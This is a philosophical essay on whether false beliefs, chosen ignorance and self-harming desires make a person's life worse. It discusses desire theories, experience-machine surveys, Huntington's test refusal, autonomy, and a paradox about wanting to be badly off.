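Another false belief is that a want is satisfied when it is not. The businessman wants a faithful wife and wrongly thinks he has one. His want is frustrated on Heathwood's simple theory, but he benefits on Heathwood's later one, which requires only that he believe the want is satisfied. The difference between the two results grows with how much he cares about his marriage. If his want has an intensity of 8, he gets −8 on the simple theory and +8 on the later one. If he came to care even more, he would feel happier, but the simple theory implies that he would be worse off. On that theory, a husband who cared little about fidelity would lose very little from the same affairs.

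The opposite mistake is awkward for the simple theory. Frank was depressed because he wrongly believed that Jim did not love him. Jim's love is what Frank most wants, so the simple theory counts it as a benefit to him. It then has to explain how badly off he is by his other, frustrated wants, such as wanting not to feel miserable. A theory of felt satisfaction, such as Heathwood's later one, explains this more easily.

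A want can also presuppose something false. Alfred, the man who mistakes a robot for a puppy, wants it to be happy, and he takes it to the park because he thinks it enjoys the grass. The robot has no feelings, so it is neither happy nor unhappy, and it isn't deprived of anything. This makes it unclear whether Alfred is failing to get what he wants.

### Conditional desires

Shaw's *Desire and Satisfaction* (2019) describes a standard view on which a desire is satisfied if what the person wants is the case, and frustrated otherwise. The robot is not happy, so on this view Alfred's desire is frustrated. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in 2008 that a desire can also be canceled, as when Tom wants to eat but then loses his appetite. It seems wrong to say that his earlier desire was frustrated if he goes to bed without supper, or that it was satisfied if he eats anyway to avoid offending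 his host.

McDaniel and Bradley hold that every desire has an object, which is what the person wants, and a condition, which must be true for the desire to apply. For an ordinary unconditional desire, the condition is trivially true. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their article, gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. The object is that Santa has a nice Christmas, and the condition is that Santa exists. Since he doesn't, the child's desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley compare this to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition fails.

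The obvious way for a theory of well-being to include canceled desires is to give them a value of zero. If Alfred's desire for the robot's happiness has an intensity of 5, he gets −5 from it on the standard view, +5 on a theory that counts his belief that the robot is happy, and 0 if the desire is conditional on the robot's being able to feel.

But we need to know which desires are conditional. *Desires with Presuppositions* treats wanting tea only with sugar, which may seem like a conditional desire, as an unconditional desire for tea and sugar together. A lack of sugar therefore frustrates it. The suggested test is whether going without is in some way bad from the person's own point of view. The post also distinguishes canceled desires from outweighed ones. If making Bob happy would kill a billion people, you would no longer choose to do it, but you would still want Bob to be happy and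 be sorry that he wasn't. Bradley agreed in a comment that this desire is better described as outweighed.

If Alfred found out about the robot, he probably wouldn't grieve over its lost happiness, because it was never capable of being happy. But he might well be upset that he had no dog for ten years. He wanted the robot to be happy, a desire he would no longer have once he knew the truth. He also wanted the company of an animal that was fond of him, which he never had. So a desire theorist can say that Alfred was worse off than he thought, but only because this second desire was unfulfilled.

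The philosopher Elizabeth Harman doubts that conditional desires are as common as they seem. A boy who wants to be a fireman when he grows up may want this unconditionally, having taken for granted that he will still want it as an adult. *Theorizing about desire* (2008) replies that treating his desire as conditional explains why he is no worse off if he loses interest and becomes a dentist. This is a reasonable motive for the theory, but if we decide that a desire is conditional because the person isn't harmed when it goes unfulfilled, we can't then use its being conditional to show that he wasn't harmed. Asking people in advance would help. A man who wants ice cream later will say that he doesn't want it if he has stopped feeling like it. But if we asked Alfred whether he wanted his puppy to be happy even if it were a machine, he might not know what to answer.

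Shaw thinks we can explain Tom's case without a new kind of desire. A desire can be satisfied in the sense that what the person wants is true, or in the sense that the desire ends in the normal way, as hunger ends with eating. Tom's desire had ended before the meal, so the meal couldn't satisfy it in the second sense, even though he did eat. This explanation works for desires that people lose. But Alfred still has his desire, so the explanation doesn't show whether satisfying it does him any good.

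### Delusions

A clinical delusion can involve all three kinds of mistake. A man might be convinced, whatever the evidence, that a television newsreader is secretly in love with him and signals this by her choice of scarf. He writes to her every evening because he thinks his letters cheer her up, and he goes to bed happy.

He is wrong about means, since his letters don't cheer her up. He wants her to love him and thinks she does, so that want is frustrated. He also wants her not to suffer too much from their separation, but this want presupposes that she misses him, so it is plausibly canceled. Much of what he does each day may depend on wants like this one. If so, the desire theory implies that these efforts neither benefit nor harm him in themselves. They are bad for him only because they keep him from things he might otherwise have wanted and got, such as the company of someone who knew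 him.

Suppose treatment removes the delusion. The man loses his happy evenings and may be wretched for a while. A theory of felt satisfaction implies that he is worse off during that time, although he may be better off in the long run. The simple desire theory may imply that he is better off at once, if he stops wanting the newsreader's love and has no new frustrated desires. But if he still wants her love and now knows he will never have it, that desire is as frustrated as before, and he has his grief as well.

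Frightening delusions raise a different problem. A woman believes that her neighbors are pumping poison gas through the wall. She wants not to breathe in any gas, and she doesn't, so on the simple theory she benefits every night. If she instead wants the neighbors to turn the gas off, her desire is canceled, because there is no gas. Neither description explains why she is so badly off. To explain that, a desire theorist has to appeal to her fear, which she hates, and her loss of sleep. This explanation seems right, but it means that the falsity of her belief doesn't make her life bad, since she would be just as badly off if the gas were real and never reached her.

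### The experience machine

These theories disagree most about pleasant mistakes, and researchers have run a series of surveys on whether people think such mistakes are bad for the person who makes them. The surveys use a thought experiment from Nozick (1974), *The Experience Machine*, in which neuropsychologists could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. You would feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and Nozick asked whether you should plug in. Unlike the businessman's case, this one doesn't combine false belief with betrayal, so people who think the person in the tank is badly off can't just be reacting to disloyalty.

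Most people say they wouldn't plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018, and 71 percent of their participants chose reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Many philosophers had treated this reaction as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person. The same reaction would count equally against Heathwood's later theory and any other theory on which only states of mind matter.

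### Staying where you are

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave different versions to groups of about 24 students. When he told them that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. When he told them that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half still preferred the machine. When he told them only that their real life was nothing like the one they had known, 59 percent preferred to stay.

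The prison result is easy to explain, since people may value reality and still not want to go to prison for it. The Monaco result is more surprising, because leaving the machine would give people both reality and a very pleasant life. De Brigard attributed it to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. If he is right, the same bias may be why people refuse Nozick's offer to leave reality for the machine.

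But leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know, and as Basil Smith objected in 2011, wanting to keep your friends is not obviously a bias. He found that 71 percent of a more varied sample from two countries would stay if leaving meant starting life again. De Brigard's result therefore probably wasn't due to his small student groups, but Smith's finding doesn't show whether the people who would stay are being irrational.

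Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Participants had to ignore the effects on other people and say what would be best for Boris himself, and about 55 percent of 77 students chose the machine. Weijers concluded that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only states of mind matter.

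That is about 40 percentage points more support for the machine than Nozick's version received, but only part of the difference comes from removing status quo bias. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) attributes 12 points to neutralizing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to reducing other irrelevant factors. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias, but it may equally make people less careful about what the stranger would give up.

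Weijers then tested how much other people matter. He asked 140 American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks, whether they should, for their own sake, accept a place in a private machine that would give them a much more enjoyable life with simulated versions of the people they loved. Forty-two percent said they should. When he told another 101 workers that their family and friends had all accepted places in their own machines and would be out of reach whether or not the workers accepted, 68 percent said they should. Much of what looks like attachment to reality therefore seems to be attachment to particular people. This supports Smith's explanation and is also relevant to the businessman, whose false beliefs were largely about whether his family loved him.

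De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to plug in. He adds the example of Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfillment. But its users know that it is simulated, so their experience suggests that a virtual life can be good without showing whether it is bad to be deceived about which life you are living.

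### Distrust of the machine

Some people reject the machine for reasons they are asked to ignore. Weijers asked participants to explain their answers and judged that 34 percent of those who refused Nozick's offer had not accepted its terms. They worried, for example, that the machine would break down. He thought another 10 percent had added something to the story, such as the idea that the machine was sinister. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the 10 percent figure, because some of these people said that the machine was unnatural, and Nozick himself refused partly because it was artificial.

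Philosophers did no better. In 2018, Guido Löhr compared them with laypeople and found such failures of imagination in the answers of 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality, against 39 percent of the laypeople. Some philosophers said they couldn't abandon a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. These may be good reasons not to plug in, but they don't show that plugging in would be bad for the person who did it. Löhr also found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople from one version of the story to another.

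When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, support for the pleasant option rose from 29 to 53 percent. But the pill also improves how people feel without giving them false beliefs about their surroundings. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether someone who would take the pill but refuse the machine dislikes tanks and electrodes or dislikes being deceived.

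### When both lives are equally happy

Another limitation of the Boris study is that it makes the machine far more enjoyable than reality. A person could think that reality is good for Boris in itself and still tell him to plug in, because he would gain so much pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In the new version, the machine also would not malfunction, and Boris would not remember having chosen. Of 81 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 73 said that he should choose the real life for his own sake. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

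The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland made a serious mistake by giving participants no way to say that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and that people who thought so should have split about evenly between the boxes. This is a good reply, though people who have to pick an answer and then explain it may come up with a reason they didn't have before.

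Even if the reply succeeds, the result doesn't show how much contact with reality matters. When two lives are equally happy, the slightest preference for reality decides between them. Someone who is almost sure that only happiness matters should still choose the real life, in case reality matters too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments also influence people's reactions to such comparisons, because only a real life contributes something to the world. Rowland's participants were told to ignore the effects on others, but Löhr's philosophers show that people often don't.

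Surveys like these can show that philosophers were wrong to expect nearly everyone to react as they did, and which details of a story change people's answers. But what most people prefer can't settle what is good for a person. Most people want to be rich, and it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The more reasonable argument is that so many people care about reality because it is good for them. This argument is only as strong as the case against other explanations, such as attachment to friends.

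Other people's answers matter even less on a desire theory. Desire theories usually escape Nozick's objection because most people want to live in the real world, and plugging in would frustrate that desire. But they imply that the minority who would rather be in the tank may be better off there. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the common assumption that the example is no problem for desire theories. If the businessman had cared only about feeling loved, the simple desire theory would imply that he had what he wanted, whatever 73 out of 81 people thought of it.

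### Deceptions that never come out

Petersen, following Feldman, gives a further reason to distrust people's reactions to the businessman: they may not really be imagining his life. If everyone around us were deceiving us, we would usually find out, because few people can act that well for years, we tend to be suspicious, and accidents happen. Readers may therefore picture a man who is about to learn the truth and be crushed by it. But the businessman never learns the truth, and Petersen thinks it seems wrong, from the businessman's perspective, to say that his life contained no well-being.

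This objection has some force against the businessman's case, where the deception depends on his wife, children and business partner all keeping up an act. It has less force against Rowland's version of the machine, which can't break down, although participants may still have doubted this. It also doesn't show that a perfect deception would be harmless. If a reader sets aside any chance of discovery and still thinks the businessman was badly off, Feldman's point gives her no reason to change her mind.

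Actual delusions seldom stay sealed off from the rest of a person's life. The newsreader's admirer will probably have his letters returned or receive a visit from the police. Someone who thinks felt satisfaction is what benefits people can therefore accept that his belief is bad for him overall, because it is likely to make him miserable. His sister could hold that view and still have good reason to want him treated before he finds out in a worse way.

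## People who choose not to know

Unlike the newsreader's admirer, the woman who refuses the medical test has chosen not to know the truth, because she would rather not hear it. She may have no false beliefs. If her father had a disease that his children inherit half the time, she can correctly believe that her own risk is 50 percent.

### Chosen ignorance, self-deception and ordinary error

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, set two conditions for what they call deliberate ignorance. The person would stay ignorant even if the information were free, and the question matters to her personally. Someone who skips a test because she can't afford it doesn't qualify, and neither does someone who ignores the results of a car auction because cars bore her. The person must also know that there is a question. The deceived businessman made an ordinary error rather than choosing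 ignorance, because it never occurred to him that his family might be pretending.

Self-deception is forming or keeping a belief against one's evidence because one wants it to be true. Suppose the businessman had found hotel receipts in his wife's coat but kept believing she was faithful because he couldn't bear the alternative. Philosophers explain such cases in two main ways.

On the intentional account, people who deceive themselves do so on purpose, much as they might deceive someone else. But then they apparently have to know the truth to hide it, and also not know it to be fooled. A plan to fool yourself also tends to fail once you are aware of it. Defenders of the account reply that a mind can be divided, or that the deception can take time. For example, a man with a poor memory might tear a page out of his diary, expecting to forget what it said. He knows the truth when he tears out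 the page, but ten years later he has forgotten it.

The philosopher Alfred Mele has defended the motivated-bias account, on which the businessman needs no plan. Because he wants his wife to be faithful, he dwells on her kind remarks, accepts the first innocent explanation of the receipts, and stops thinking about them sooner than he would if they belonged to someone else's wife. He may never believe the truth.

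Refusing to find something out can make it easier to deceive oneself, but a person can do one without the other. The woman who refuses the test and still thinks her risk is 50 percent isn't deceiving herself.

### Refusing the Huntington's test

Huntington's disease is incurable and gradually damages a person's movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about twenty years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits the full mutation becomes ill if they live long enough. Since 1993, healthy adults have been able to find out from a blood test whether they carry it.

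Most people at risk of Huntington's disease don't take the test for it. *Huntington's disease*, a primer for general physicians, reports that under 20 percent request it, mainly because no treatment would change the course of the disease. *It's being part of the big picture*, a study of why people take part in Huntington's research, gives a range of 15 to 26 percent. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined the study. Fewer than 10 percent took it over about ten years.

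People decline predictive genetic tests for different reasons. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists worries about the effect on children, fear of a bad result, and a decision not to know. In Britain, insurers may also ask to see the result if someone applies for more than £500,000 of cover. A person who refuses the test only because of insurance isn't choosing ignorance in Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's sense, which requires the information to be free.

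Many of the untested people in the American and Canadian study were also far too optimistic. At each visit, an investigator who did not know their genetic status examined them for signs of the disease. Those with signs that the investigators considered certain put their chance of carrying the gene at 52 percent on average, and 11 percent of them thought they had no chance of carrying it. The untested people were optimistic in their plans too. They had retired at the same rate as people who knew they did not carry the gene, while people who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to have retired.

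Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people benefit from looking forward to a good future as well as from living it. In this model, an untested woman can choose how likely she thinks she is to become ill, but she has to act on what she believes. Once she has taken the test, she can no longer choose what to believe.

Suppose a woman has a 50 percent risk of illness. Looking forward to a healthy life is worth 10 to her, looking forward to illness is worth nothing, and she will eventually lose 6 if she plans for the wrong future. If she skips the test and believes she is healthy, she gets the 10 and has an even chance of losing 6, for an average of 7. If she takes the test, she will plan correctly but has only an even chance of getting the 10, for an average of 5, so she does better not to know. If she would lose 14 instead of 6, she would average only 3 without the test,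 and should take it.

On this model, people who avoid the test are not necessarily making a mistake. But the model treats pleasant anticipation as a benefit even when it rests on a false belief. Someone who refuses the experience machine because it would deceive her may not accept that.

Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, offer another explanation for some of the optimism. The disease damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own impairments. Patients underrate their own difficulties but judge other people's accurately. One study they describe followed people who already knew they carried the gene until some developed visible symptoms, and half of those who did failed to notice the symptoms when they began. Oster's model also implies that the proportion of people who say they have no risk should never rise as the signs become clearer,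 but in her data it was highest among those with the clearest signs.

Two people can refuse the same test and give the same hopeful answer, one because she is frightened and the other because the disease has affected her awareness. Only the frightened one is deceiving herself. It is hard to say how well people fare after refusing. According to *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease*, researchers have largely ignored people who refuse testing, and these people may have little contact with health services.

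### How common it is not to want to know

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero asked 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain whether they would want to know the answers to ten questions. Among the Germans, 88 percent did not want to know when they would die, and 90 percent did not want to know when their partner would. When they imagined being newly married, 86.5 percent did not want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. Many also declined harmless information. Seventy-seven percent did not want to hear the result of a soccer match they were watching on video, and 40 percent did not want to know the sex of an unborn child. The Spanish results were similar, and only about 1 percent of participants in either country wanted to know everything.

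These questions were hypothetical, since nobody can tell people when they will die. Oster and colleagues point out that more people say they would take a genetic test than actually take one, so the survey may underestimate how often people would choose not to know.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero think that people choose ignorance to avoid regret. In their model, each possible answer to a question has a positive or negative value for a person, compared with not knowing. She asks the question only if the value furthest from zero is positive. In one of their examples, a 50-year-old would get a value of −50 from learning that she will die early and +20 from learning that she will live long, so she doesn't ask.

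The theory predicts that people who avoid risky gambles will choose ignorance more often. They did on all ten questions, but the difference averaged only 4 percentage points, so the support is modest. Even if people follow this rule, it may not serve them well, because it ignores probabilities. The 50-year-old would refuse to ask even if an early death were extremely unlikely.

Not knowing the ending is part of the enjoyment of the soccer match, as it is with the detective novel. Nobody thinks the viewer's pleasure is defective because she lacks that fact. A sensible information condition therefore has to distinguish ignorance that spoils a person's endorsement of her life from ignorance that doesn't.

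### When the two conditions disagree

The woman who refuses the test is content with her life. If she carries the gene and would think differently about her life if she knew, the information condition discounts her contentment. But nobody indoctrinated, coerced or exploited her into refusing, so the autonomy condition gives us no reason to question her decision not to find out.

The two conditions are logically consistent, because one applies to her satisfaction with her life and the other to her refusal. Sumner can say that her decision was autonomous but left her without well-being. But his theory is supposed to respect her own view of what matters in her life, and part of that view is that she would rather not know this fact.

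The same problem arises with Petersen's businessman who would rather not be told the truth because it might spoil his enjoyment of his life. Petersen may be right that readers would judge this man's life more favorably, but the example leaves out what the man thinks he is avoiding. He may suspect an affair, or only that his children find him dull.

### What she would say if she knew

Following Sumner, we could go by how she would judge her life if she were informed. But the news would change the life she is judging. If a doctor told her at 30 that she carried the gene, she might say that her life was ruined, but she would be judging life with the knowledge, which she has avoided. We need her informed judgment of the years she spent not knowing. She might call them the happiest of her life, or regret having spent them saving for an old age she won't have.

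Two sisters might refuse the test for the same reasons and be equally content, though only one carries the gene. If she knew, she would say she had wasted her twenties. On this approach, her happiness doesn't count, but her sister's does. The result is strange because both sisters knew they might carry the gene and made their plans anyway, though a defender of the information condition can accept it.

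Railton consults the informed self differently, through an ideal adviser who knows the test result. Suppose the result is bad, and the woman would spend the next fifteen years watching her hands for a tremor if she learned it. The adviser can know all this and want her not to know. An informed-endorsement view can therefore imply that ignorance is good for someone, at least as a means to a better life. If the result is good, the adviser would presumably want her to hear it and be relieved.

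The woman can't use this advice, because if she learned that her adviser wanted her to skip the test, she could work out the result. The view may explain why refusing turned out well or badly for her, but she has to decide without knowing which it will be.

If the deceived businessman has a month to live, his adviser may want him never to find out that his family doesn't love him, but she would still prefer that they did. Even if ignorance is the best thing available to him after the betrayal, the betrayal may still have harmed him.

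### Honoring the refusal

We could instead take the woman's refusal at face value. She knows what the test is for, nobody has pressured her, and she prefers not to know the result. If her own attitudes determine what is good for her, this preference should count as much as any other, and we have no reason to discount her contentment because she lacks a fact she chose not to learn.

This works fairly well for the woman, but it confuses not wanting to hear something with not minding whether it is true. A man who refuses to look at his wife's messages because he is afraid of what he would find must care whether she is faithful, or he would have no reason to be afraid. His refusal is good evidence that learning the truth would hurt him, but not that his marriage is going well by his own standards. Someone can honor his refusal by not telling him, without concluding that he has what he wants.

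A better question is whether he would still refuse if he knew what kind of thing he was avoiding. The woman clearly would, because she already knows that the test would tell her whether she will develop a particular disease. The same is true of James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero report that when he had his genome sequenced, he asked not to learn whether he had a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. The businessman might not refuse. If he imagines that people are keeping only minor embarrassments from him, his refusal doesn't cover an affair and an embezzlement.

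It is hard to decide how precisely to describe the hidden fact when asking someone whether he wants to know it. "Something about your family" is too vague to help the businessman, and "your wife's affairs" tells him what he did not want to hear. A doctor can often avoid this problem by describing every possible result before the test. A friend who has just seen the businessman's wife with another man can't, because raising the subject would make the businessman suspicious. The friend has to judge what the businessman would say without asking him.

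Also, passing this test shows only that the refusal was well informed. The sister who carries the gene passes the test, but she might still look back on her twenties with regret. If so, her choice was reasonable given her uncertainty but turned out badly for her.

### Bad for her but hers to choose

An objectivist can say that the woman's ignorance is bad for her but that the decision is still hers, as it was for the cheerful wife. Badhwar thinks a person has to understand the important aspects of her life, and whether she will develop a fatal disease is surely one of them.

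But it isn't clear that the woman lacks anything she needs. She knows that she may become ill, and she may have thought about it honestly and made arrangements for either outcome. That seems a good way to live in accordance with the truth, even though she is missing one fact. An objectivist who thinks that knowledge is only one good among several can also conclude that refusing the test was best for her overall, if knowing the result would have taken away years of enjoyment. Objectivists have a stronger case when an untested participant with obvious symptoms tells the investigator that she has no chance of carrying the gene, provided that her denial comes from fear and not from the disease itself.

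### Whether ignorance makes a decision less autonomous

Leaving the decision to the woman makes most sense if the decision is really hers, and some bioethicists doubt that it is. Rosamond Rhodes wrote that a person who chooses to remain ignorant of relevant information is "following a path without autonomy." Taylor (2024) argues against this common view in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*.

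Rhodes's worry about uninformed choices is more plausible when it concerns later decisions, such as having a child or taking out a long mortgage without knowing whether one will become ill. Taylor notes that it need not concern the refusal of information itself. If it did, as the philosopher Jason Hanna points out, nobody could ever voluntarily choose not to inform herself.

Taylor thinks that even those decisions can be fully autonomous. He describes Seamus, a Scot who knew raccoons only from cartoons and thought they were a few inches long. When he first saw real ones in America, he called the police to report monsters. He called only because he held a false belief. But autonomy is self-direction, and Taylor argues that knowing the true size of raccoons doesn't help us determine whether Seamus directed his own actions.

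Being deceived is different, in Taylor's view, because the deceiver takes over the decision. A doctor who lies about a drug's side effects so that her patient will take it has decided for him, but if she is honestly mistaken about them, the decision is still his. Arnon Keren and Ori Lev hold the more moderate view that false beliefs reduce autonomy but ignorance does not. On either view, the woman who refuses the test and has an accurate idea of her risk loses no autonomy by not knowing the result.

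Taylor argues that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. He imagines a patient whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin. She agrees to a biopsy, believing that it involves only a tube down her throat. Her decision is autonomous, but she has not consented to the incision. Similarly, a patient who tells her surgeon to spare her the details may be making an autonomous request. But if one of those details would have made her refuse the operation, Taylor's argument suggests that she has not consented to it.

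Taylor's conclusion gives us a reason to let the woman's refusal stand, but no reason to think that refusing was good for her.

### A choice hidden from oneself

The woman who openly refuses the test can explain her reasons, and she can change her mind if someone discovers a treatment. Suppose another woman keeps missing her appointments for the test because she is terrified. She tells her friends that she has nothing against the test but is too busy, and she believes this.

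On the motivated-bias account, she may not have made a choice for anyone to honor, because fear has affected what she remembers and which excuses she finds convincing. On the intentional account, she has chosen not to know and has hidden the choice from herself. Taylor's reasoning suggests that this choice could be autonomous, since nobody else has taken control of it. Christman's account implies that it isn't, because he requires a person's reflection on her desires to be free of self-deception.

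Christman's requirement seems right here. The woman can't reconsider a decision that she doesn't know she has made, so if a treatment became available, she might keep telling herself she was too busy. But his other question, whether she would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it, is of little use, because paying attention would have ended the self-deception.

The man who tore the page out of his diary has a better claim to have acted autonomously, because he knew what he was giving up and could have kept the page. A person can therefore autonomously arrange to be ignorant or even mistaken later on. It is much harder to see how a choice could be autonomous if she was hiding it from herself all along.

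### Ignorance at other people's expense

Refusing a test can affect other people. A woman who carries the Huntington's gene has a 50% chance of passing it on to each of her children, so they have an interest in the result too. In other cases, people avoid information because it concerns someone else.

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), describes an experiment that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang designed to study chosen ignorance. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and their choice also determined whether another person received $1 or $5. At first they did not know which amount the other person would get if they took the $6, but they could find out by clicking a button. Forty-four percent chose without clicking it.

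Grossman and Hua collected 14 studies that used the same game. Overall, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) stayed ignorant, and the proportion ranged from 16 to 73 percent across studies. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a larger analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40 percent avoided the information. People acted altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when they received it automatically. Vu and colleagues think that many people use ignorance as an excuse to be selfish and still think well of themselves.

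Not all of these people were making excuses. Grossman and Hua say that inattention may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. In one experiment, ignorance became much less common when participants had to choose whether to see the information, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it.

Those who avoided the information on purpose got an extra dollar and kept a clear conscience. Their ignorance may have been morally wrong without being bad for them. On Sumner's theory, it matters whether they would be ashamed to learn what they had done, and someone who avoids the information to protect her self-image probably would be. Either way, the argument for letting the woman refuse the medical test doesn't apply to them, because their ignorance harmed someone else.

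### Whether comforting illusions help

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people tend to think a little too well of themselves, their control over events and their prospects, and that these illusions help them be happy, care about others and work productively. Badhwar questions the evidence and argues that people can be both realistic and happy.

In a study that Klinowski and Paulsen cite, among people who had developed symptoms of Huntington's disease, those who did not notice the symptoms were less likely to report depression. This is weak evidence that not noticing made them happier, because people who can't recognize their own clumsiness may be equally bad at recognizing their own low mood. Unawareness can also be dangerous, for example when someone keeps driving, and it can delay treatment for the symptoms that doctors can relieve.

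Good evidence that illusions make people happier would settle only part of the dispute, because Badhwar could accept it and still deny that these people had well-being.

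## Wanting what harms you

Unlike the woman who refuses a medical test to spare herself pain, the guilty man who took a miserable job was looking for pain. He doesn't seem to be missing any facts. He applied because he knew the work was dull and exhausting. Heathwood takes the man's case from Richard Kraut, who argued in 1994 that desire theories are too accepting of people's actual desires.

### Who wants the harm itself

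Most people who want something harmful don't want the harm. One way to check is to imagine that the thing stopped being harmful. A heroin addict would be happy if the drug no longer damaged her health, and someone who gave his brother a kidney would be glad to learn that losing it had done him no harm. But a man who took a boring job to punish himself out of guilt does want the harm, so if the job became interesting, he would have to find a worse one.

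A woman with anorexia resembles the addict if she wishes she could be thin without endangering her life, but she is more like the guilty man if she starves herself because she thinks she deserves to suffer.

The kidney donor knowingly gives up some of his own good for something else he values, so he isn't wrong about what is good for him. Heathwood sets such cases aside in his 2005 paper, using Robert Adams's term "idealistic" for desires that lead people to sacrifice their welfare for virtue, knowledge, dignity or other people. Like the gift of the last slice of pizza, these cases make it hard for a desire theory to explain what the person has sacrificed. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, denies that desires always move people in proportion to their strength. On this view, the donor could want to keep his kidney more than he wants anything else and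 still give it away. This explains some sacrifices, but not the sacrifice of a donor who cares most about his brother's recovery.

Severe depression can take away a person's desires instead of giving her harmful ones. A woman who wants almost nothing has few desires left to frustrate, so critics say that desire theories can't explain why she is badly off. Mariqueo-Russell thinks they can, because she may still want to see her friends even though the desire no longer gets her out of bed. He also argues that people have standing desires and aversions about how they feel, and she presumably hates feeling as she does. This explanation is weakest if she is numb and doesn't mind. An objectivist can still say that she is badly off because she has lost her friendships and pleasures.

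### The miserable job

Heathwood treats the guilty man much as he treated the man at the polluted river. Getting what he wants is good in itself for him, but bad all things considered. Being bored means wanting to be doing something else, so a boring job frustrates the man's desires throughout the day. If these frustrations come to 12 and his satisfied wish to be badly off has an intensity of 5, his total is 5 − 12 = −7, and the theory implies that he is badly off.

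In the river example, the harm depended on chance, since the water might have been clean. But Heathwood thinks the guilty man's wish is necessarily bad for him. The man gets his wish only if he is badly off, so the benefit of getting it can never outweigh everything that is going wrong for him.

This gives the right result overall, but it oddly implies that the guilty man is better off than a colleague who hates the job just as much but took it only for the money and has no wish to suffer. Leaving the pay aside, the colleague's total is −12, while the guilty man's is −7. The theory also implies that the guilty man would be better off still if he wanted to suffer more. If a therapist reduced his wish from 5 to 2 and he stayed in the job, his total would fall to −10. Heathwood could reply that self-hatred is unpleasant, so easing it would remove other frustrations, and that a man who hated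 himself less would probably quit. Both are likely, but neither will satisfy anyone who thinks that the man gains nothing from getting his wish.

### How the wish leads to a contradiction

The guilty man's frustrations are much larger than his wish, but in cases where they are not, the theory contradicts itself. Fred Feldman pointed this out in 2004, and *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (Bradley 2007) examines the problem at length.

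Let *w* be the strength of the man's wish to be badly off, and let *o* be the total from all his other desires at a given time. Being badly off means having a total below zero.

- If he is badly off, he gets his wish, so his total is *o* + *w*. This is consistent only if *o* + *w* is below zero, which means that *o* is less than −*w*.
- If he is not badly off, he doesn't get his wish, so his total is *o* − *w*. This is consistent only if *o* − *w* is zero or more, which means that *o* is at least *w*.

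So when −*w* ≤ *o* < *w*, neither answer is consistent. Suppose *w* is 5 and *o* is −2. If the man is badly off, his total is −2 + 5 = 3, so he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, his total is −2 − 5 = −7, so he is badly off.

There is no contradiction with the miserable job, where *o* is −12. There is also none if the rest of his life is going well and *o* is 8, because then his total is 3 and he doesn't get his wish. The problem arises only for people whose lives are otherwise middling, compared with how much they want to suffer. There may be few such people, but a theory of well-being shouldn't contradict itself about any possible person.

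Bradley shows that some other theories have the same problem. People who object to the experience machine may be drawn to the view that pleasure is worth more when the thing a person is pleased about is true. Suppose a man has a pain worth −15 and is pleased that his life is going badly, and this pleasure is worth 20 if his life is going badly and 10 if it isn't. If his life is going badly, his total is 5, which means it is going well. If it isn't going badly, his total is −5, which means it is. A simpler hedonism, on which truth makes no difference to the value of a pleasure, avoids the contradiction.

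Heathwood's later theory seems to escape it too, because a person benefits from believing that he has what he wants, whether or not he does. If *o* is −2 and the man believes that he is badly off, he gets his 5 and has a total of 3, so his belief is false. If someone convinced him of this, he would think that his wish had failed, and his total would drop to −7. His old belief would then be true, but returning to it would bring his total back to 3 and make it false again.

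### Ways out of the paradox

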